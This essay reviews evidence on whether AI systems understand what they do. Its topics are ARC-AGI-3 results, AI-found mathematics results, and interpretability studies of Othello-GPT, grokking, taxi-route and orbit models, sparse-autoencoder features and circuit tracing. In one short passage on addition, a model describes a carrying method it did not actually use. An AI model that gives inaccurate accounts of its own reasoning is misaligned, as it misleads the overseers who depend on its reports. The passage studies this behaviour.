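Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up as it played. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan to change the lengths of two coloured mechanisms in a particular order. In another it recorded its position, that it was carrying nothing, and that it was facing west. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness where it could run code. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added combat rules and patrol movements. Another script compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

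These notes look very much like a world model that anyone can read. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product now builds them, but thinks the key question is how robust the ability is. However, a model could write sensible notes and choose its moves in some other way. To rule this out, someone would have to change a note and check whether the next move changed to match. ARC Prize reports no such experiment.

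Mitchell's group found that on the simpler puzzles, models often produced the right grid without using the intended rule. This could also happen in ARC-AGI-3, but a mistaken rule should be harder to sustain there. One that works on one level may fail on later levels, which combine several rules, and every action wasted on it lowers the score. Apart from some easy opening levels, the designers also rejected any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

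Astra may have trained on many similar games, and the score can't rule this out because the formula counts only the actions taken during the test. Human testers also bring a lifetime of experience, including of video games. Even so, "familiar" is a poor description of a game whose rules and goal Astra had to discover for itself, and which the designers had made unlike the published ones.

The largest companies' models are not the only ones with this ability. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that runs an open-source model on one graphics card without internet access. Its agents try a few actions, record in files which rules they have confirmed and which they have ruled out, and reuse the files later in the game. The entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without adjusting any weights on the test games.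 Because it was built for this competition, it doesn't show the same breadth as a general model that can also play the games.

ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and it wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Unlike most of life, the games have fixed rules, no element of chance and a definite end. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per attempt. The Foundation is now preparing ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says will target an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones.

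### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematicians might say that AI systems had already been tested on such tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI could point out that the model had also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for decades. The conjecture says that if a network stays connected whichever link is cut, one can choose a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice.

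A model cannot have memorized the answer to an open problem, because no one knew the answer when the model was trained. Its solution could still be a routine application of a known method that no one had bothered to try. A solution is therefore stronger evidence against the critics if the method is new and people had already tried hard to solve the problem.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. The problem is to place n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Square grids do well. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, a point in the middle has 12 others at distance one, four along the grid lines and eight at a slant, because 3² + 4² = 5². Finer grids allow more such directions, but the number grows very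 slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better than these grids, and the model proved that some can. Many able people had worked on the problem over those 80 years.

#### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is a good case for judging novelty because its statement is short and a counterexample is easy to check. It concerns maps that take several numbers and return equally many, using only addition and multiplication. One example is

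(x, y) → (u, v) = (x + y², y)

This map can be undone in the same way, since y = v and x = u − v². The map (x, y) → (x², y) can't be undone, because it sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0).

A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches areas near each point. With two variables, it is

J = (∂u/∂x)(∂v/∂y) − (∂u/∂y)(∂v/∂x)

For the first map, J = 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 everywhere. For the second, J = 2x, which varies and is zero along a line. The conjecture is that if J is the same non-zero number everywhere, another map of this kind undoes the original. To refute it, someone needs a map with constant, non-zero J that sends two different points to the same place.

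By July 2026, such a map in three variables had been found with Anthropic's model Fable. It refutes the conjecture for three or more variables, because any extra variables can be left unchanged, but it does not settle the case of two. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Three polynomials in three variables, with terms up to the fifth degree, have 168 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10⁸⁰ combinations, far too many to try.

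Something must therefore have guided the search toward places where a solution might lie. This is evidence against the view that the system just strings together likely text, though it doesn't show how much of the guidance came from the people who worked with Fable. A counterexample also differs from a theory because it shows that something exists, but mathematicians may still have to work out why.

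#### Fluids, logic and 722 manuscripts

A public dispute arose over where the ideas came from in an AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster told Live Science that OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge, with a lot of help from AI, proved that infinite speeds can occur without an outside force.

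The proof is correct regardless of who is right about the credit. But if Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a difficult human idea very quickly, which is a lesser achievement than having the idea. A similar question arises about the Riemann hypothesis, which Faisal credits to Alpöge "working with Claude". Results with no human collaborator are easier to interpret.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis comes closer to this. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. Better algorithms had reduced this to about 1.31ⁿ, and the hypothesis was that the time must always grow at least as fast as cⁿ for some fixed c above 1. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof by its AI that the hypothesis is false.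 Anthropic reports in its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

This result counts against the view that the systems only reproduce what their training text makes likely. A large literature had assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard, so a likely continuation of that literature would probably have assumed it too. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. This suggests that existing techniques were enough once someone had found the idea, but the same is true of many celebrated human discoveries, and nobody had found this idea before. Whether P equals NP is still open, so the refutation does not affect the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues about human-like AI,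 or the gap in its proof.

Famous successes don't show how often the systems fail. The most useful evidence of that is the 722 manuscripts OpenAI posted on 6 October, because the number of attempts is known. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The manuscripts solve or make progress on 372 of these problems, a little over 9%. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes such checking. Human readers have to check the other 400 or so.

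These were research problems, and a mathematician who made progress on 9% of them from a single request would be extraordinary. The sign error shows that the model can still write a convincing proof that is wrong, but human mathematicians make the same mistake, so the error doesn't show that the model lacks understanding.

### The reply that proofs can be checked

Critics can accept all these results and still argue that mathematics is a special case. A proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can often determine which. Developers can therefore let a model attempt millions of problems, reward the attempts that pass the check, and repeat. After training, thousands of agents can try ideas and discard those that fail. Most human work has no such check. Before Astra appeared, *ARC-AGI-3* made a similar argument that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of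 it and the field supplies an exact measure of correctness. Marcus also expects Astra to do best where answers are verifiable, and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

This explains well why mathematics advanced so fast, but it doesn't mean the successes were mere trial and error. A checker can reject a wrong proof but can't suggest a right one, and a system with no idea where to look among 10⁸⁰ candidates couldn't search them in any practical amount of time. Mathematicians also test their ideas and discard most of them, and we don't conclude that they lack understanding. The best systems understand a good deal of mathematics in the performance sense, which requires using concepts correctly in new cases. Proofs alone can't show whether these systems also have internal states that represent how the parts of mathematics are connected.

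*ARC-AGI-3*'s claim about knowledge has held up less well than its claim about checking. The paper said that human reasoning, unlike AI reasoning, is not bound by knowledge of a field. That was doubtful even then, because hardly anyone can reason about fluid equations without years of study. Astra then mastered games designed for the paper to need almost no prior knowledge. But those games, like proofs, have definite right answers, since the player finds out when a level is complete.

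The reply is therefore strongest as an argument about breadth. Skill in proving theorems and winning games is poor evidence of skill in work where success is a matter of judgement, such as choosing a research question worth a year's effort. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

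## Small models trained on a known world

To tell whether a network has an internal model of its subject, researchers need to know what a correct model would contain. Nobody has a complete description of everything a chatbot's training text covers, so some researchers train a small network on data from a miniature world, such as a board game, whose rules they know completely. They can then check whether the network learned those rules or a substitute that usually gives the same answers.

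Such experiments can show that a network trained only to predict sequences can develop a correct internal model, and that a network can predict almost perfectly without one. A single example is enough to establish either point. But the experiments can't show how often large language models have correct internal models of the things they write about, because a game has a few fixed rules and no ambiguity, and a computer can generate millions of examples of it.

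### Othello from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs already on the board, which can change many times in a game.

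In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "F4", and the network learned to predict the next one. It received no rules and no picture of the board, and nothing in its input showed that F4 is next to F5. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before.

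There are far too many possible games to memorise, but the network might have stored many partial ones. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one particular opening move. Othello has four possible openings, so this removed a quarter of all possible games. The copy's error rate on games it had not trained on was still only 0.02%.

### Reading the board with a probe

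If the network doesn't rely on stored games, it may be keeping track of the board. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and each layer passes a list of 512 numbers to the next. Li and colleagues recorded these numbers after each move and trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from them whether a given square was empty, black or white. They then tested the probes on cases not used in training.

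A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time, and the best probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. But the probes were small neural networks, so they might have worked out the board themselves from traces of the moves. Li and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights. That probe's error rate stayed above 25%, so most of the computation must have happened in the trained network.

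A linear probe gives clearer evidence because it only adds up the 512 numbers with fixed weights, so it can do very little computation of its own. Li and colleagues' linear probes, which classified discs as black or white, had error rates of at least 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time.

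The labels matter because the players alternate, so a disc that is "mine" on one turn is "yours" on the next. A probe for black discs would have to reverse its answer after every move, which a fixed sum can't do. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a representation, since the researchers may have guessed the wrong form. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

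### Changing the board inside the network

A network could hold information about the board without using it. The theorems about capable agents also left this possibility open. Researchers can test whether the network uses the information with an intervention, in which they change the network's internal activity and check whether its output changes as predicted.

Li and colleagues kept the list of moves the same but adjusted the numbers inside Othello-GPT until the probe's reading of the board showed one disc in a different colour. If the network uses this internal board to predict moves, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board, including some that are illegal on the real one. It did so almost perfectly. Its predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 0.12 moves per case, compared with 2.68 without the intervention.

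They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average error was only 0.06. This is strong evidence against memorisation, because no stored game could supply the right moves for such a board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later got equally good results with a much simpler intervention, adding a fixed list of numbers that stood for "mine" or "yours" on the chosen square.

### How the network works out the board

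*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network updates its internal board and then uses it to find legal moves. This account fits the second half of a game less well. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the right moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network uses a simpler method when few squares are empty, since nearly every empty square is then a legal move. Interventions on the internal board still changed the network's predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both methods.

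The network's way of computing the board is also less elegant than the rules of Othello. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, describes one unit that follows a rule about four neighbouring squares. If A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the unit marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule ignores the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct the result. It also applies only to that part of the board. The researchers found hundreds of other units that each detect arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. They concluded that the network probably relies on a large collection of such local rules, though they could not rule out that it had also learned a general one.

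A comment on the report suggests this may be close to the best the network's design allows. A person can start from the board after the last move and flip a few discs. Othello-GPT can't feed the board it has computed back into its first layer, so it has to work out the position from the whole list of moves each time.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish keeping track of the state of a world from grasping a principle that unifies many facts about it. Othello-GPT clearly does the first. The evidence that it does the second is weak, because a person who knows how discs flip could also play on a ten-by-ten board, where rules about particular squares would be of little use. Other game-playing networks may do more. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found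 that the chess program Leela internally represents good moves it could make later in the game, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations.

### Addition on a clock

Modular addition gives a clearer example of a network learning a principle. It is the arithmetic of clocks, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023) used a clock with 113 hours, which allows 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums. They trained a one-layer network on 30% of the sums and tested it on the rest.

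The network soon got every training sum right but nearly every other sum wrong, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its score on the other sums rose quickly to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". According to Beckmann and Queloz, someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation.

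By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the finished network used. It turns numbers into angles, adds the angles, and looks for the answer that matches the total. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so the sum 9 + 5 would go like this:

1. 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°.
2. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°. That is the position of 2 o'clock.
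3. Each possible answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where a and b are the numbers to add and w is 30°. The score is 1 for c = 2, about 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, on the opposite side of the clock.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them using formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

For 270° and 150°, this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°.

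On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring numbers are only 3.2° apart, so the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network separates them more clearly by using five clocks, whose hands turn by about 45°, 112°, 131°, 134° and 166° when a number increases by 1. If the five scores count equally, the right answer gets 5 and its neighbours get about −2.

To check this explanation, Nanda and colleagues deleted the components of the network's output that belonged to the five clocks, and its performance fell to the level of guessing. When they deleted everything else, the network did slightly better than it had with nothing deleted.

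The network started to learn the clock method after about 1,400 passes, well before its test score jumped. The method developed steadily over the next 8,000 passes, but the score stayed low because memorised answers still dominated the output. The score rose sharply only when the network lost those answers, which happened because the training procedure also kept shrinking the weights. This favoured the clock method, which needed less weight than memorisation.

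Without this shrinking or some similar pressure, the networks never switched from memorising to the general method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such research, reports that the idea of two competing methods also led researchers to correctly predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method can go back to memorising if training continues on far fewer examples. The same type of network can therefore memorise or learn a rule, depending on its training, so knowing that a program is a data-driven algorithm isn't enough to tell which it has done.

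The finished network is extremely narrow. It can't add on a clock with 114 hours. Yet it understands its one task very well in the internal-structure sense, since it represents how all the numbers are related and uses this to produce its answers. A system can therefore be narrow and still have this kind of understanding, although large language models may not add in the same way.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

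Othello-GPT passed a simple test by predicting legal moves. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how weak that test can be. In a game where players can drop a disc into any of seven columns that isn't full, and each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time without keeping track of anything.

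Researchers trained three neural networks on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Each route listed a start, a destination and a direction for every turn. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest under varying traffic, and the third from random routes. All three almost always suggested legal turns. The first found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

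Vafa and colleagues then used two stricter tests. The first checked whether a network allowed the same continuations after two routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. The shortest-route network passed only 10% of the time, and the random-route network 50%. The second checked whether a network could identify the continuations that were legal after one route but not after another that led to a different place. The random-route network identified nearly all of these, but the shortest-route network identified only 20%.

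A program also drew the street map implied by the routes of the network trained on random routes. It started with the real intersections and added false streets only when a route could not otherwise be followed. The resulting map had streets pointing in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a much better map, so random errors didn't explain the result.

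In the last test, the networks had to cope with detours. At each turn there was some chance that the experimenters would replace the network's choice with a random legal one. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
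| Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes in the training data had roughly 40 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would affect about a third of trips. About a third of the shortest-route network's trips failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a trip fail. Critics warn about this kind of sudden failure.

### A good map and a lost driver

The random-route network was less of a failure than its strange map suggested. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map in its internal activity. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position correctly from this activity at least 90% of the time. They could also recover 89% of the street connections they tested.

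To test whether the network used this map, the researchers changed its internal record of its position to a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position, which it never did without the change.

Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the network has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns in a list of 1,600 numbers, so when the signal for the current position is weak, the network can confuse that position with another. This happens mostly on long rides that are still far from their destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test used to draw the map. Vafa and colleagues' comparison with random slips could not detect this, because losing track of position produces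 different mistakes from occasional random slips.

When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the position signal, the share of rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. Success on a severe version of the detour test rose only from 63% to 72%, so there is direct evidence that losing track of position explains only some of those failures. Losing track of position and having an inaccurate map can both ruin a ride, but they have different remedies. A network that loses track of its position may need more practice on long rides, and Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on them.

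Their defence doesn't cover the shortest-route network. By the same standard, they could read only 13% of intersections reliably from its activity, and it failed every ride in the severe detour test. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello, where a network trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Experts and efficient drivers rarely get into odd situations, so their records show little about how to get out of them.

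The random data sets were also much larger, which may explain some of the difference. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the varying-traffic network was trained on ten times as many routes as the shortest-route network and coped no better with detours. This should worry developers of language models, since most text comes from people trying to say something sensible. Reinforcement learning may help, because it lets a model make its own mistakes and learn from the results.

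### Orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force of gravity proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. His law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses can't solve. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law.

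Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits extremely accurately. Then they tested how well it generalised to a new task, working out the forces on planets. Someone who already thinks in terms of gravity should need only a few examples to do this. The researchers gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system and trained it a little further, but it predicted the remaining forces poorly.

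In a larger version of the test, the researchers had a program search for the formula that best described the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law of gravity. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple comparison model, the same search found Newton's law, so the search itself worked.

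A light planet and a heavier one follow practically the same orbit around a sun, so the network may have had no way to learn a planet's mass. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this problem by including two true forces from each test system in the extra training. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose movements depend on both masses, and again got a nonsensical law.

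They applied the same method to Othello, with networks of several designs. When they trained a network further to draw the board, it often put discs of the wrong colour on some squares, but the board it drew still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. They conclude that such networks often recover only "enough of" the board to find the legal moves. This is compatible with the interventions on Othello-GPT, which showed that it uses a representation of the board to predict moves. A network can have a representation that serves one task and still make little use of it when it learns another.

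Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of the failure with orbits to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word. The network started training with no information that interval 3,500 was next to interval 3,501. It learned this only roughly, so a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud in its internal map. A network that can't measure distances accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

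Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary coordinates instead, and added small errors to the training data to make the networks robust to their own errors. When they gave a network a long record of past positions, it fitted an ellipse and continued it, an approach similar to Kepler's. When they gave it only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the gravitational force.

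The restriction works because a few points aren't enough to fit an ellipse, but two are enough to apply Newton's laws. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

Without gravity, the planet would not accelerate, so each step would repeat the last. To predict its motion better than by assuming this, the network has to work out the sun's pull.

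Their test was easier than the original in one respect, because the sun always had the same mass. As Liu and colleagues emphasise, their changes are simple and contain little information about gravity. But they already knew that predicting motion with Newton's law requires only the recent past. Someone looking for an unknown law would not know how much of the past to leave out of the network's input.

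## What is found inside large language models

Researchers studying large language models have no complete set of rules to check against, unlike those studying Othello models, so they mostly start from the network's internal activity. They divide it into parts, find out what each part responds to, and change some of the parts to see how the answers change.

### Features

Most single units, or neurons, in a large language model respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, a pattern of activity spread over many neurons, and these patterns overlap. Overlapping patterns can interfere with one another, but the interference is limited because a space with thousands of dimensions has a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions, and any one passage of text involves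 only a few of the concepts. Interpretability researchers call these directions features. The patterns for "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT are examples. Beckmann and Queloz treat the idea of overlapping features as a useful working hypothesis that may turn out to be wrong.

A probe finds only what researchers have thought to look for. To find features without guessing them first, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained a second network on the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, a chatbot that Anthropic had released that March. This second network, called a sparse autoencoder, has to rebuild each recorded list of numbers, x, by adding up directions from a large dictionary:

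x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed list of numbers, each d is a direction of length 1, and each f is that feature's strength, which is zero or positive. Training reduces the squared error of the copy plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths.

The penalty affects which directions end up in the dictionary. Suppose the activity is (3, 4). The autoencoder could build it from 3 units of the direction (1, 0) and 4 units of (0, 1), a total strength of 7. If its dictionary contained the direction (0.6, 0.8), it could use 5 units of that direction instead, so the penalty would be smaller. A combination that is common in training therefore tends to get its own direction, and researchers hope that such combinations correspond to things the model represents.

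The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, but 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 were active on each token. Reconstructions of the model's activity from these features captured at least 65% of its variance. Anthropic lists features for San Francisco, lithium, immunology and function calls in computer code.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

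Researchers name a feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. They named one of Claude 3 Sonnet's features "Golden Gate Bridge" this way. The name is a guess about what the feature represents, and researchers can test it by checking whether the feature responds to the bridge in varied forms and to little else, and whether changing the feature changes the model's behaviour.

Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Greek, Korean, Russian and Vietnamese. Each time, the bridge feature had the highest average activity of any feature. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on activity from text. Templeton and colleagues call this a basic check. They could not measure how often the feature fails to respond to texts about the bridge, because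 they had no unbiased way to collect such texts.

Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 cases in which the feature was active, to find out what else activates it. The text was nearly always about the bridge when the activity was strong, but might be about a similar bridge or another San Francisco landmark when it was weak. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the feature is active, so the name gives a false sense of security. Both observations can be correct if most of the activity is weak. Templeton and colleagues point out that strong activity affects the output most, so the name is a fair description of the feature when it is strongly active, though a poor guide to everything that activates it.

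The third check is to turn the feature up and see how the model's replies change. According to Anthropic, Claude's replies then begin to focus on the bridge. When researchers set the feature to ten times its highest natural strength and asked Claude about its physical form, it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature influences what the model writes, but such a setting never occurs in normal use, and a large enough increase might disrupt a model in many ways.

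Two features for computer code give more precise evidence. One responded to many kinds of programming error, including division by zero and misspelt variable names, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When Templeton and colleagues suppressed it, the model gave the output that a faulty program would have produced if the bug had been fixed. The other feature responded to functions that add, including those that add only by calling another function. When they turned this feature up while the model processed a function that multiplies its inputs, the model gave 3 as the output for the inputs 1 and 2. If turning the feature up had merely disrupted the model, it probably would not have produced the correct sum.

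### Following a computation

A feature shows that a model represents something, but understanding in the internal-structure sense also requires connections between representations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They replaced many of its neurons with a stand-in made of 30 million features and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones. The resulting diagram describes the stand-in, so they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in the real model.

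Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". This suggests the model hadn't just memorised the answer from a similar sentence. The model named other state capitals when the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, and gave words that weren't capitals when they suppressed the features for naming a capital.

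They then asked the same question about Oakland, recorded the features for California, and put them in place of the Texas features in the Dallas question. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence about Dallas can't explain that answer. But the diagram also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operated alongside the two-step method. *ADAG* (2026), a paper on automating this kind of analysis, reports that another group found very similar steps in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so the two-step method is not limited to one company's model.

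In another experiment, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features the researchers identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time. The replacement features had to be several times stronger than normal, but the result suggests that the languages share part of the computation.

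A model trained to predict the next word can also prepare for words further ahead, as Lindsey and colleagues found by studying how one wrote rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. They found planned rhymes in only about half the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed some plans.

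The tracing also worked on a simple medical case. Researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache, pain in the upper right abdomen and abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which other symptom to check. It suggested visual disturbances, and the diagram showed that it reached this answer through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. When they suppressed those features, the model suggested reduced appetite instead, which fitted its second candidate diagnosis, a disorder of the biliary system. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, use this case to distinguish copying medical phrases from connecting symptoms through a disease. The symptoms were typical of preeclampsia, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle an unusual patient.

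### How language models add

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method gives the exact sum as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from it, because any other number with the same last digit is at least 10 away from the sum.

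When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. A model's plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence of how it reached an answer.

The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is in effect a memorised entry in an addition table, but the model also uses it well outside arithmetic problems. For example, it helped predict the publication year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. If a journal publishes one volume a year and volume 1 appeared in 1960, volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998, because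 9 + 9 ends in 8.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for the neurons that do arithmetic in four open models. They identified a set of components that accounted for 96% of the performance, and about 200 neurons per layer were enough for those components to work well. Most of the important neurons followed simple rules. In 226 − 68 = 158, for example, one neuron slightly favours every answer between 150 and 180. A rule favouring answers that end in 8 would narrow these to 158, 168 and 178, and further rules could separate those three. The right number gets support from the most rules, though no single rule gives the answer.

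Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to one of these rules. The match could be loose, since they accepted an overlap of just over 60% between the sums that activated a neuron and the sums the rule covered. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe the arithmetic differently in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They find that the models represent numbers on circles, much like the small network that learned to add on a clock. The two descriptions partly overlap, because a neuron that responds to every number ending in 5 follows a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, and a circle with ten positions represents the same pattern. Nikankin and colleagues consider such repeating patterns only part of a more complicated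 mechanism.

A result from 2026 favours a more general method, at least in one model. Queloz and Beckmann report that Feucht and colleagues found a single addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, consisting of just 28 neurons in one layer. The model uses it for ordinary sums and for questions about months, days and hours. To find the month eight months after June, it works roughly like this:

1. June becomes 6, and the question becomes 8 + 6.
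2. The shared mechanism adds the numbers on circles with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions.
3. On the circle with 5 positions, the answer 14 looks the same as 4, 9 or 19. The circle with 20 positions separates them.
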